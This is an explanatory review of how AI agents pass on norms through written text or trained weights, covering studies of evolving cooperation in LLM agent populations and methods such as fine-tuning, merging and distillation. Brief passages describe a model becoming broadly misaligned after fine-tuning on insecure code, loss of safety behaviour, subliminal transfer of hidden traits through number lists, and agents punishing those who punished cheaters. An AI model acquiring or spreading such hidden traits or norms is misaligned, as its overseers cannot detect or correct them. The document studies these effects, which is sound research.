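# Written strategies versus trained weights as what agents inherit

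## What does it mean for an agent to inherit text or weights?

AI agents built on language models can pass on what they have learned in two ways. In text inheritance, an agent leaves written advice or notes that its successor reads before acting. In weight inheritance, a developer trains the lesson into a neural network and gives the successor the network's weights, which are the numbers set by training. The difference matters for norms, the rules of conduct that members of a population follow and expect others to follow. A norm of cooperation, or a safety rule such as asking a person before deleting files, may exist only as a line in an agent's instructions, or training may also have put it into the network. It is not obvious whether a norm lasts longer in text or in weights over many generations of agents.

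### Models, contexts and agents

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, building the answer one piece at a time. The answer depends on the model's weights and its context. The weights are the numbers inside the network, billions of them in a typical model. Training sets them, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The context is the text the model takes in when it answers, including instructions, notes and the conversation so far. Two copies with identical weights behave differently in different contexts, so one model can tutor schoolchildren for one company and book flights for another. Each company writes its standing instructions into a system prompt, a block of text at the start of the context that users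 often never see.

An agent is a model with instructions, a memory outside the network, and tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides it into the model, the context (prompt and memory), the tools, and the architecture that connects them. In the survey's notation, an agent's policy, meaning the probabilities it assigns to its possible next actions, depends on a pair θ = (ψ, C), where ψ is the model and C the context. Text inheritance passes on some of C and leaves ψ unchanged, while weight inheritance passes on a changed ψ. The survey counts a change as evolution of the agent only if it persists. By the same standard, an instruction that would otherwise disappear at the end of a conversation is inherited only if a person or program stores it and loads it into the next agent.

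### One lesson through both channels

Suppose an agent plays a game in which each round pairs it with a stranger. It sees how much that stranger gave to someone else in the previous round, then decides how much of its own stock to give. The stranger receives twice that amount. No pair meets twice, so an agent can benefit from giving only through its reputation. The agent does well by following a one-line rule: help those who helped others. Biologists call this kind of cooperation indirect reciprocity, and *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studies populations of agents that play such a game.

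In the text channel, that line appears in the successor's context, and the successor's weights are the same as its predecessor's. At each decision, the model processes the line together with the facts of the round (this stranger gave away 60% last time, say), and the line makes a large gift more likely. Without the line, the successor plays as though the predecessor had never existed. Vallinder and Hughes add a stage in between. A new agent receives the strategies of the better-scoring half of the previous generation, with an instruction to modify them, and writes its own one-sentence strategy, which then appears in its prompt at every donation. This rewriting step, in which a model produces the successor's text from the inherited text, plays the role of mutation in biology.

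In the weight channel the line need never exist. A developer collects the predecessor's decisions, pairs each with the situation in which the agent made it, and trains a copy of the network on the pairs. For every pair the training program calculates how probable the network makes the recorded decision and moves the weights slightly in the direction that makes it more probable:

w ← w + η ∇ log p(a | x; w)

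Here w stands for the weights, x for the situation, a for the recorded decision and η for a small step size. After enough of these steps, the network gives generously to givers even when its context contains only the facts of the round. The successor runs on the new w. No one can identify a single weight that holds the rule, because training spread the change across a great many of them.

Neither a written strategy nor training on behaviour fully determines the rule an agent inherits. The strategy "help those who helped others" does not specify whether a stranger who refused to give to a known miser has failed to help, so the model that reads it has to decide. Under the simplest scheme in the theory of indirect reciprocity, any refusal counts against the one who refuses. Under the more elaborate norms that Vallinder and Hughes review, refusing someone with a bad reputation is justified and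 does not harm the refuser's reputation. All eight types of norm that can keep cooperation stable in the standard two-reputation model have this feature. Training on behaviour can be ambiguous in a different way. If nearly every stranger in the records was a giver, the records fit both the intended rule and "give half to everyone", and the network may learn either.

### Can such a population evolve?

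Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals vary, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents. A population that meets all three will change by natural selection. These conditions do not require genes, since Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and named cultural inheritance as one that would work.

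His original wording of the heredity condition required a correlation between parents and offspring in fitness itself, but it is enough for the trait to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, gives an example. If tall individuals leave more offspring in one generation and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects how many offspring they leave.

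When agents inherit text, variation comes from chance in how the model picks its words, so two newcomers given the same advice write different strategies. Heredity comes from the resemblance between a new strategy and the earlier ones it was based on. Agents differ in reproduction because only the richer half of the population supplies advice to newcomers. Vallinder and Hughes expect that outside the laboratory, users and companies will do the selecting by keeping the agents that do their jobs better.

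Weights vary because of different training data or random differences between training runs. Heredity is exact, because copying a file reproduces every number. Some versions reproduce more than others when developers keep training them and drop the rest, or when thousands of people download one published model and nobody downloads its rival. A firm that trains one model and trains it further a year later has a lineage (agents whose weights or text descend from one founder) but no competing variants, so even a large change in the model is not due to selection.

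Godfrey-Smith also argues that heredity requires only that parents and offspring be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. A strategy that a model rewords every time can therefore still evolve. He adds that variation can be biased in one direction, even a useful one, though selection then explains less of the outcome. A language model told to improve on some advice is hardly a random source of variation, and neither is a training program. Both text and weights can also pass on what an agent learned during its own life, which defines Lamarckian inheritance.

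### Genotype, phenotype and the missing reader

Biologists distinguish an organism's genotype, the type it belongs to by its hereditary material, from its phenotype, its characteristics, such as size, shape or pattern of movement. The Danish plant physiologist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced both words in 1909, after breeding experiments with beans. Dietrich and DiMarco (2026) recount in *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction* that Johannsen's phenotype was statistical, the centre around which measurements of a trait cluster. That older sense suits language models fairly well, because the same agent in the same situation may give 40% on one run and 55% on the next, and an experimenter measures an average.

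In the natural mapping, the inherited text or weights are the genotype and the agent's conduct is the phenotype. Dietrich and DiMarco describe the relation between genotype and phenotype as many-to-many: different genotypes can give the same phenotype, and one genotype can give different phenotypes depending on environment and chance. This part of the biology carries over, since two differently worded strategies can lead to identical donations, and one strategy can lead to a range of them.

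The analogy with DNA fails because an agent can inherit text without inheriting what interprets it. Text does nothing until a model's weights interpret it, and an operator can replace that model overnight. DNA does nothing without a cell either, but an organism receives a working cell along with its DNA, and cells in all living things translate genes by nearly the same code. It is probably better to treat the pair (ψ, C) as the genotype, and text inheritance as passing on half of it. Weights need software and a context before they produce any behavior, but an agent that inherits them also inherits the interpreter.

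*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models in 96 workplace scenarios, giving each the same description of a rule-abiding assistant and the same three memories of resisting pressure. The added text raised Gemma's share of rule-following decisions by 5.8 points, to 97.1%, but had no effect distinguishable from zero in GLM or DeepSeek. Those two null results are limited evidence because all three models were given the task's rules throughout and followed them more than nine times in ten even without the added text, which left little room for improvement. The models' stated loyalty did not help predict their behavior, since each one declared a strong commitment to the rules before every run.

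An inherited text can also make an agent perform worse. *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied skills, which are bundles of instructions, scripts and reference material that an agent loads when a task calls for them. Anthropic's published spreadsheet skill raised gpt-5.4's pass rate from 59.0% to 67.5% but lowered the smaller gpt-5.4-mini's from 48.0% to 39.5%. A comparison of the two models' working steps showed that gpt-5.4 inspected and checked its work at points where the skill never told it to. After an automated procedure wrote the missing steps into the skill, gpt-5.4-mini rose to 51.5%, and gpt-5.4, using the version adapted for the smaller model, reached 81.3%. So the stronger model had been supplying part of what the original skill seemed to contain, but not reliably.

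Other comparisons also suggest that a text's effect depends on the model that uses it. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026), one skill text improved six models by between 1.8 and 9.5 points, while another skill made GPT-5.4 two points worse. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a test in which eleven models used system prompts optimised for one another, and the borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the best prompt templates fail to transfer even between models of the same family.

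### What an agent can inherit

The table lists the main things a successor can receive. Merged weights combine the parameters of two or more trained networks. An imitating successor is a network that learns from another model's outputs (distillation).

| What passes on | Who can read it | Who can edit it | What a change costs | Does it work with another model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Anyone with access to the file | The developer or the deploying company | Some typing, then testing | It loads anywhere; the effect varies |
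| Strategy sentence | Anyone with access | A person, or the model that rewrites it | One call to a model | It loads anywhere; the effect varies |
| Memory notes | Anyone with access, if patient | Usually the agent itself | One or more calls to a model | Partly; it depends on writer and reader |
| Skill files or code | Programmers and models | Programmers and agents | An edit and a test run | Code often does; instructions less reliably |
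| Fine-tuned weights | Nobody directly; people test the behaviour | Whoever can run training on them | Training data and computing time | No; they fit one network design |
| Merged weights | Nobody directly | Whoever holds the parent networks | Little computing, then testing | Only between compatible networks |
| Imitating successor | Nobody directly, though people can read the training examples | Whoever picks the examples and runs the training | Producing examples, then a training run | Yes; the successor can have a different design |

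Text is cheap. Vallinder and Hughes paid $10.21 for a complete run of twelve agents over ten generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $0.09 with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The readability of text is worth somewhat less than the table suggests, because a person who understands an inherited text may still be wrong about its effect. The study that tried one skill text on six models also had GPT-5.4 judge, from the wording alone, which of two skills would work better. It chose correctly 46.4% of the time, no better than chance. When the true gap was five points or more, it was right only 15.8% of the time, so the skill it preferred was usually the worse one. Its overall accuracy rose to 73.8% when it was given criteria drawn from actual results.

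The stricter the format of inherited text, the less its usefulness depends on which model reads it. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, had two small open models take over each other's memories. With free-form notes, accuracy rose by 9.9 points in one direction of transfer and fell by 13.3 in the other. Some of that difference probably comes from the models that wrote the notes, since in a preliminary check one model's notes kept 85.6% of the needed evidence and the other's kept 64.5%. With records in a fixed format of subject, relation and value, accuracy hardly changed. *SkillCraft* (2026) gives a similar result for skills that an agent calls like a function, with defined inputs. On eight hard tasks, the skills that Claude wrote succeeded every time, whichever of four models ran them. Eight tasks is a small sample, but the result is easy to explain,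 because a model only has to supply the inputs and the computer does the rest in the same way for every model.

Agent code therefore shares properties with both text and weights. *Code Is the Body* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) describes a system in which a new agent receives a copy of its parent's code, prompts, tools, skills and tests, and must pass the inherited tests before the system records its birth. It does not receive the parent's private memories. It also inherits no weights, because the language model is an outside service that the owner can replace. People can read and edit what the agent inherits, as they can with text, and the code runs the same way under any model. But a model must still interpret the prompts, and Zhao and Zhao have not measured whether an agent behaves the same way after its model changes.

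## How do populations inherit written strategies, and do they learn to cooperate?

Agents can evolve through text alone if a program keeps repeating one cycle of play, selection and rewriting. Experiments differ in the details, but the usual procedure is this:

1. The experimenter asks a model to write a strategy for each agent in the first generation, or supplies the first texts by hand.
2. The agents play a game, each with its own strategy in its context at every decision.
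3. The program adds up the scores.
4. It keeps the texts of the agents that did well and discards the others.
5. It shows one or more of the surviving texts to a model, with an instruction to rewrite them, and the answer becomes a new agent's strategy.
6. The new population plays, and so on for as many generations as the experimenter can afford.

Nothing here changes the weights w. A new strategy s′ is a sample from the texts the model might write, given the instruction and the k parent texts in its context:

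s′ ~ p(· | instruction, s₁, …, s_k; w)

Since w is the same at every birth, any habit in the model's writing re-enters the population each time. A model that tends to word things generously could make a population more generous even without selection.

How a written strategy changes when it is inherited depends heavily on the instruction and the number of parents. In a blind paraphrase, the model rewords a single parent without being told what would be better, so any changes in meaning are accidental. In directed rewriting, the instruction gives a direction, such as "more cooperative" or simply "better". In synthesis, the model reads several parents and composes one text from them. This resembles sexual recombination, except that the model may average the parents, take a clause from each, or ignore them.

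### From evolving programs to evolving personalities

The method comes from the automatic search for computer programs. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to generate mutations and collected a varied set of good solutions instead of a single best one, according to *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026). *Promptbreeder* (Fernando and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to prompts and also had the model rewrite the instructions it follows when rewriting them. Engineers now use such methods to tune prompts for ordinary tasks, as an alternative to reinforcement learning.

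In *An Evolutionary Model of Personality Traits Related to Cooperative Behavior*, Suzuki and Arita (2023) used short texts as genes in a population playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each scores 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0. Each of the 30 agents carried a personality description of about a dozen words. Suzuki and Arita asked a small model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, how someone with that personality would move after each of the 16 possible histories of the last two rounds, and stored the answers as the agent's fixed strategy.

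Agents left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. Most offspring inherited the text unchanged, but in 5% of cases the model rephrased it to be more cooperative or more selfish. In Suzuki and Arita's example, one small rewording changed the character a lot, from a team player whose self-interest frequently wins out to a collaborative spirit with occasional self-interest.

Cooperation rose and fell over 1,000 generations. In the run described in most detail, the share of cooperative moves fell to about 20%, climbed above 70%, dropped to about 10% and rose again near the end. The mutation prompt allowed changes toward either more or less cooperation, so it doesn't explain the swings by itself. They look more like the familiar cycle in which defectors invade a cooperative population and then do badly against one another.

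Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, let the agents talk to each other. Seven GPT-4 agents took a test on which they could cheat to gain about 30 extra points. They then discussed the results, and any agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another. Here too the genes were personalities of about ten words, which the model rephrased, and selection ran for 40 generations. Cheaters soon disappeared in two of the five runs, while one run had a high rate of cheating. The paper attributes the differences to the personalities in the starting pool. In a separate test without selection, almost everyone in some groups cheated, and agents in those groups punished anyone who punished cheating, on the grounds that doing so disturbed the peace. Discussion can therefore produce norms that the designer would not want.

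### The donor-game experiment

Vallinder and Hughes ran their experiment in December 2024 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, all since replaced by newer models. Each agent starts with 10 units and alternates between giving and receiving for 12 rounds. The prompt sets the goal of finishing with as many units as possible and states that the top half will survive, but omits the number of rounds. Before deciding how much to give, the donor sees what the recipient gave in the previous round, what that gift's recipient had given the round before, and what the agent before that had given.

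In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, the six richest of the 12 agents carried their strategies into the next generation word for word. Six new agents read those strategies and the final scores before writing their own, so they could draw on several parents, and they were instructed to modify what they read. Each run lasted ten generations, with five runs per model and ten more Claude runs reported in a supplement.

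One Claude agent in the first generation chose to give 40% of its stock in the opening round. After that, it gave the average of the shares last given by the recipient and the two earlier agents in the chain, but never below 10% or above 70%. Suppose a donor using this rule has 74 units and meets a recipient with 56. If the recipient last gave 60% and the two earlier agents gave 50% each, the average is 53.3%, so the donor gives 39.5 units and keeps 34.5. The recipient gains 78.9 units, about double the gift, and has 134.9. Their combined holdings rise from 130 units to 169.4, but the donor has lost more than half its wealth and depends on its next partner to reward the gift.

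Such gains compound. The table gives the average wealth after 12 rounds if every agent always gave the same share.

| Share given each time | Average final wealth |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Final wealth therefore exaggerates differences in generosity. In the published charts, Claude's populations reach thousands of units, on a scale that runs to about 6,000. Gemini's scale stops at about 600 and GPT-4o's at about 40. The hundredfold gap between Claude and GPT-4o could arise if Claude's agents gave a share roughly four times as large. Even the best Claude run was far below the maximum possible.

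Claude's populations grew richer on average from generation to generation. GPT-4o's started low and grew poorer in all five runs. In several Gemini runs, populations grew richer for a while before cooperation collapsed. The pattern was the same with a multiplier of 1.5 or 3 instead of 2.

Claude succeeded in three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of its stock on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population is doomed to mutual defection if its initial generosity falls below some threshold. The idea is plausible, but five runs are weak evidence for it, because even if initial generosity had no influence, the three successful runs would rank above the two failures one time in ten.

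In one variant, donors could also spend some of their units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and made themselves poorer. The option changed little for GPT-4o. Claude's populations ended up richer than without punishment, but its agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, so the punishments themselves can hardly account for the gain. The threat of punishment may have helped, or the gain may be due to chance, given how much Claude's runs varied.

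### How the strategies changed

Vallinder and Hughes print one strategy from a randomly chosen first-generation agent, which is the averaging rule used above, and one from the tenth generation. The tenth-generation Claude agent starts by giving 62%. After that it takes a weighted average of the three figures, with 76% of the weight on the recipient's own last gift, 19% on the next and 5% on the oldest. It then adds 19 percentage points and keeps the result between 28% and 89%. A separate formula gives a much smaller gift to any recipient that gave less than 24%, and the strategy also makes some minor adjustments.

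Faced with the same recipient as before, this agent would give 76.6%, whereas the first-generation agent would give 53.3%. If the recipient had given only 10% last time, this agent would give 33% and the first-generation agent 36.7%. The later strategy gives more to generous recipients and slightly less to stingy ones.

It also changes whether an agent gains by giving more. Suppose an agent with wealth W gives one extra percentage point, or 0.01W. In the next round it will be a recipient, and its donor, with wealth W′, will see the larger gift. Under the first-generation rule, the donor adds a third of a point, which is worth about 0.0067W′ after doubling. Under the tenth-generation rule, the donor adds 0.76 of a point, worth 0.0152W′ after doubling. If the two are equally wealthy, each extra unit given brings back 0.67 units under the first rule and 1.52 under the second, as long as the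 gifts stay between the lower and upper limits. Vallinder and Hughes cite a similar condition from theory, that simple reputation systems resist free-riders if qb > c, where b is the benefit of a gift, c is its cost and q is the chance that the donor knows the recipient's record.

The evolved rule has a weakness, though: an agent that punishes a miser receives less than one that is equally mean to a generous partner. Under the stable norms described earlier, an agent that refuses a miser keeps its good reputation. For example, if an agent gave 33% to a partner who had given 10%, with a 50% gift before that, the next donor under the evolved rule would give the agent 48.5%. If the partner had given 50% instead of 10%, the next donor would give 56.1%.

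When Vallinder and Hughes cut the record from three gifts to one, cooperation grew less strongly among Claude agents, and Gemini's improvement vanished. They suggest that the longer record may allow norms that distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones, or that it may just reveal how generous the population is. The printed Claude strategy fits the second explanation better, since it uses the older gifts as further evidence of general generosity, but it is only one strategy.

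In GPT-4o's example, by contrast, a first-generation agent opened by giving 20%, and a tenth-generation agent opened by giving 6%, adding 7 points if anyone in the chain had given more than half. In a population that starts at 6%, nobody gives more than half, so the increase never applies. Gemini's strategies contained no percentages in either generation and changed mostly in vocabulary.

Inherited text also picks up useless clauses, which selection can't remove because they don't affect the score. For example, the tenth-generation Claude strategy includes a bonus for the final 14% of rounds, but the agents never learn how many rounds there are, so they can't apply it.

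### What made Claude's populations generous?

Vallinder and Hughes consider three explanations, but their data don't show which is correct. First, Claude agents gave more from the start, though not much more than Gemini agents. Second, the Claude agents' strategies may have rewarded givers enough for generous agents to survive. Third, selection favoured more generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run, but Vallinder and Hughes call this effect quite weak.

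The third explanation is rewriting bias, a model's tendency to change texts in a consistent direction regardless of the payoffs. Claude newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and GPT-4o newcomers were often less so. In the best run of each model, the average donation rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. Rewriting bias could produce figures like these without any selection. Vallinder and Hughes say a proper test would compare newcomers' strategies against a fixed background population, and they leave it to later work. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes a condition without selection because of this possible bias.

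It is also uncertain how much a freely rewritten text takes from its parents. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2026), in *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators*, studied prompts for a negotiation game on the model gemini-3.1-flash-lite. The model read three sample replies from one agent, the donor, and rewrote another agent's prompt with a request to adopt 30% of the donor's approach. The researchers measured the change on a scale from 0, the rewritten agent's original behaviour, to 1, the donor's behaviour. They subtracted the change that occurred when the requested share was zero, because paraphrasing alone shifts behaviour. Free rewriting moved the agent's behaviour 0.10 towards the donor's. When the model instead condensed the donor's replies into short rules and the program appended them to the old prompt, the behaviour moved by 0.33.

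Chong and colleagues then let populations of twelve agents evolve for 40 generations, three times with each method. Under free rewriting, the average score rose from 0.66 to 0.74. Removing the weaker prompts could explain this whole rise, because the best of the twelve original prompts had scored 0.77 at the start. With appended rules, the average reached 0.85, but these populations lost variety. By the end, between five and ten of the twelve agents in each were copies of another agent.

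Newcomers in the donor game read the survivors' strategies, which give them more information than three sample replies would, so they may well inherit more. Claude's tenth-generation strategies look like elaborations of earlier ones. But a rising average alone doesn't show that agents inherit what made their parents successful.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) raises two further objections, both about the donor game. Cooperation is not an equilibrium when the number of rounds is finite, and the game assumes a central source of information about everyone's conduct. A donor in the last round gains nothing by giving, so a donor in the round before, who can foresee this, has no reason to give either, and so on back to the first round. Vallinder and Hughes did not reveal the number of rounds, so their agents could not reason this way. The objection about information is harder to answer, because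 agents outside the laboratory would often depend on gossip, which can be false.

Every population ran on a single model, but deployed agents will meet agents built on other models. The printed strategies suggest that the tenth-generation Claude agent would give 29% to a GPT-4o agent that had given 6%, and would probably receive about 6% if it then met another such GPT-4o agent.

### Newer models

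The studies closest to repeating this work on newer models also changed the game and the form of inheritance. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6) to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma and turn them into code. In populations of twelve, successful agents then replaced others until only one of the three attitudes remained. The strategies were never rewritten during this process, so the experiment isolates selection.

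When the attitudes started in equal numbers, aggressive strategies won 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and the prompt, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. In the other two, neutral strategies, which also cooperate most of the time, won slightly more often. Cooperation's advantage largely disappeared when eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive and a tenth of all moves were flipped at random. Aggressive strategies then won 52% to 77% of runs, around the 67% expected by chance.

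GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models, whereas GPT-4o had come last in the donor game. The games differ too much for a direct comparison, but a ranking of companies by their models' cooperativeness may change with the next release.

Results were much worse in large anonymous groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each chose a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. Users tended to copy the choices of peers with higher payoffs. They could not copy a peer's strategy, so each drew a new one from a set that the chosen model had written under the same instruction. After 2,000 generations in groups of 64, only 9% to 19% of users still gave the public-spirited instruction, depending on the game, and welfare was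 4% to 23% of the possible range. In groups of four, 18% to 56% of users gave that instruction, and welfare was 57% to 91%.

In one of the three games, a contribution of one unit doubles in value and the group shares it equally, so the contributor gets back 2/n units in a group of n, which is half a unit among four players and about 0.03 among 64. The agents saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round, not who, so no one could earn a reputation. Vallinder and Hughes had given their agents a way to earn one. The two experiments suggest that inherited instructions to cooperate depend on institutions that reward cooperation, although they also used different models and games.

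### One rule for the whole group

In all these experiments each agent has its own text, but a group can instead share one. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had agents fish from a shared stock that regrows, without telling them how their catches translated into long-run results. At the end of each round, every agent proposed a short norm and all of them voted on the proposals. The winning norm went word for word into every agent's context for the next round. The agents could also see how their peers were doing and imitate the successful ones.

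Gupta and colleagues removed these features one at a time and measured how many rounds passed before the stock collapsed or an agent starved, up to a limit of 50. Groups with neither voting nor information about peers lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Groups with only information about peers lasted 17.6, and groups with only voting lasted 27.1. Groups that began with selfish norms lasted 38.2 rounds with voting alone. Imitation may even have harmed these groups, because the most successful fisher in the short run is often the one depleting the stock.

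The benefit depended on the model. With voting alone, groups running on GPT-4o lasted 16.7 rounds, and those on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B averaged 32.3. Groups on different models proposed different norms and acted on them differently. DeepSeek-R1 groups kept adjusting their target, while GPT-4o groups left theirs almost unchanged. Poor copying cannot explain the gap in survival, because every agent received an exact copy of the norm.

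Agents can pass on strategies without votes or parents through a shared store that any of them can read and edit. If old entries decay, a text lasts only as long as agents keep writing it down again, which favors texts they find worth repeating. Groups of three agents, with no memory beyond a single turn, have kept such stores going and worked out ways to manage them without being told how.

It is also possible to evolve the shared text from outside. Kumar and colleagues put six agents on a grid where they gathered materials for two building projects, and treated each complete set of rules as an individual in an evolving population. A rule set's fitness was a score for the whole society:

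S = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C

P is productivity, V is the share of agents that survive, and C is the amount of conflict. After 30 rounds of mutation and selection, the best rules scored 0.556. Rules that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in one attempt scored 0.332, and a human-written set about being helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249. The best rules were concrete, such as depositing any needed material immediately. The comparison somewhat favors the evolved rules because only they were refined through repeated trials.

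Cooperation is easier to reach when whole societies compete than in the donor game, where agents compete with members of their own population and so can win by taking more than they give. When societies compete, a rule that enriched one agent at the others' expense would lower the society's score.

The choice of score can largely determine the result. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) evolved one rule set for a team of cooperators and another for a team of free-riders, with both teams paying into the same pool. Over 30 generations, the cooperators' score rose from 0.37 to 0.78 and the free-riders' from 0.18 to 0.78. They conclude that the free-riders had to learn to contribute to escape punishment. But each team's score rose with the use of the pool and fell with free-riding inside the team, so the free-riders earned points for contributing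 even if nobody punished them. When the free-riders' fitness depended only on how badly the cooperators did, the cooperators' score stayed near 0.20. The main result comes from a single run, though runs with three other multipliers had similar results.

In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) directly compared rules that agents voted on with rules that evolved. In their version of the game, six agents each receive ten tokens a round and decide how many to put into a pool, which grows by half before the group divides it. The evolved rules were to contribute all ten tokens, announce this intention, and spend one token punishing a player who had contributed less. Groups with these rules scored 0.472 on the same kind of scale, compared with 0.376 for groups that voted on their own rules. The evolved rules also did better in a grid world, but neither method helped when agents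 traded in pairs.

None of the 30 groups that voted, across the three settings, proposed that players pay to punish one another. Niranjani and colleagues attribute this to the agents' reluctance to pass rules that sanction their own members. But one of the typical voted rules they print is a 5% penalty for low contributions, so the agents did not oppose all sanctions. The voters may have had less opportunity than the evolutionary search to find the better rule. The search had 30 iterations to experiment, and its prompt included the game's payoffs and the scoring formula, while the voters in the pool game had four votes during a game they were also trying to survive.

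The evolved rules did worse when circumstances changed. Niranjani and colleagues lowered the multiplier to 0.75, so every token in the pool lost a quarter of its value and the sensible contribution was zero. Groups that voted under the new conditions scored 0.536. Groups with the inherited rules were still told to contribute all ten tokens and punish anyone who held back. They scored 0.477, below even the groups with no rules.

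## How are trained weights passed from one agent to the next?

Trained weights can be passed on unchanged, because a successor can run on the same file as its predecessor. A written strategy, by contrast, is usually rewritten by a model before the successor receives it, which alters it. But developers rarely just copy the weights. They also train the copy further, average it with another network, or use its outputs to train a new one, and the successor may then inherit much less from its predecessor.

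### Copying the file

An exact copy has the same weights as its parent, so it can act differently only because its context differs or because it picks words partly at random. Parent and offspring must have the same architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections), because the weights file only lists the numbers that fill that arrangement.

An operator can confirm within seconds that two weight files are identical, but can't tell by reading them whether they encode "help those who helped others" or "give half to everyone". To find out, a developer has to watch how the network acts, and tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. Anyone can read a norm written as text, by contrast, but the norm may change after ten rewritings.

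### Copying followed by training

Most offspring are copies that a developer has trained further. In full fine-tuning, training may change every weight. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the parent's weights and trains a small addition to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write the result for each table of weights W₀ as

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

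where B and A are two thin tables that training fills in, r is the rank (the number of columns in B and of rows in A), and α sets the size of the change. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, an addition of rank 8 needs only 65,536. The parent survives intact inside such an offspring, and anyone who removes the addition gets it back. After full fine-tuning, the parent is gone unless someone kept the old file.

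In both cases the offspring keeps the parent's architecture, and training may change more than the developer intended. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known example, a model that became broadly misaligned after Betley and colleagues fine-tuned it to write insecure code. A model that trains on its own outputs can also lose safety behaviour that nobody meant to change.

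Population-based training turns copying and training into an evolutionary process. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) describes training many networks side by side with different hyperparameters, the settings of the training program, such as the step size η. From time to time the program copies the weights of the best performers over those of weaker ones, perturbs the settings, and lets training continue. An offspring might start with its parent's weights and a step size of 0.0012 instead of 0.001. The mutation changes only the settings, and the weights diverge as training continues. The settings can change again at each copying, so the method finds a schedule of settings instead of one fixed set. Jaderberg and colleagues applied it to machine translation and image generation, and *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training*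 (Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019) uses it to train a speech synthesiser.

The program selects networks by whatever score the developer chose. It copies the winning network's whole file, so any norm that network has spreads too, even if the norm doesn't affect the score.

### Merging two networks

A merged network has two parents. In the simplest merge, each new weight is an average of the parents' weights in the same place:

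w = λw₁ + (1 − λ)w₂

where λ is the share given to the first parent. The parents need the same architecture, and usually a common ancestor as well. A toy network shows why. Suppose it has two units, each of which multiplies the input x by a weight and outputs the product if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the network adds the two outputs. With weights 1 and −1 it computes the size of x without its sign. A second network with the weights −1 and 1 computes exactly the same thing. Their average has the weights 0 and 0, and it outputs zero for everything.

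Averaging two networks is much safer when both were fine-tuned from the same base model, because their matching units mostly stay in the same places. Averaging still changes every weight on which the parents differ, and the merged network does not necessarily behave like an even mix of the two. A norm that only one parent had may survive the merge or disappear, so the developer has to test for it.

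### Distillation

Distillation trains a successor, the student, on the outputs of a predecessor, the teacher. It copies no weights, so the student can have a different size or design. The developer can train it on text that the teacher wrote, or on the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next piece of text. Training on probabilities reduces the quantity

L = −Σ p_T(v | x) log p_S(v | x)

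where x is the text so far, the sum runs over the possible next pieces v, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. L is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. Probabilities carry more information than samples: a sample shows that the teacher wrote "7", while the probabilities also show that it nearly wrote "4".

The student learns to match its teacher on the training examples, and what it does elsewhere depends on how it generalises. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can pick up a trait from its teacher even when the trait is absent from the examples, an effect they called subliminal learning.

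### Traits hidden in number sequences

The experiment, which many groups have repeated, has four steps:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls.
2. The experimenter asks it to continue lists of numbers, such as 192, 437, 362, and discards any answer that contains anything but numbers.
3. A student that starts from the same base model trains on those lists. It never sees the prompt about owls.
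4. The experimenter asks the student for its favourite animal.

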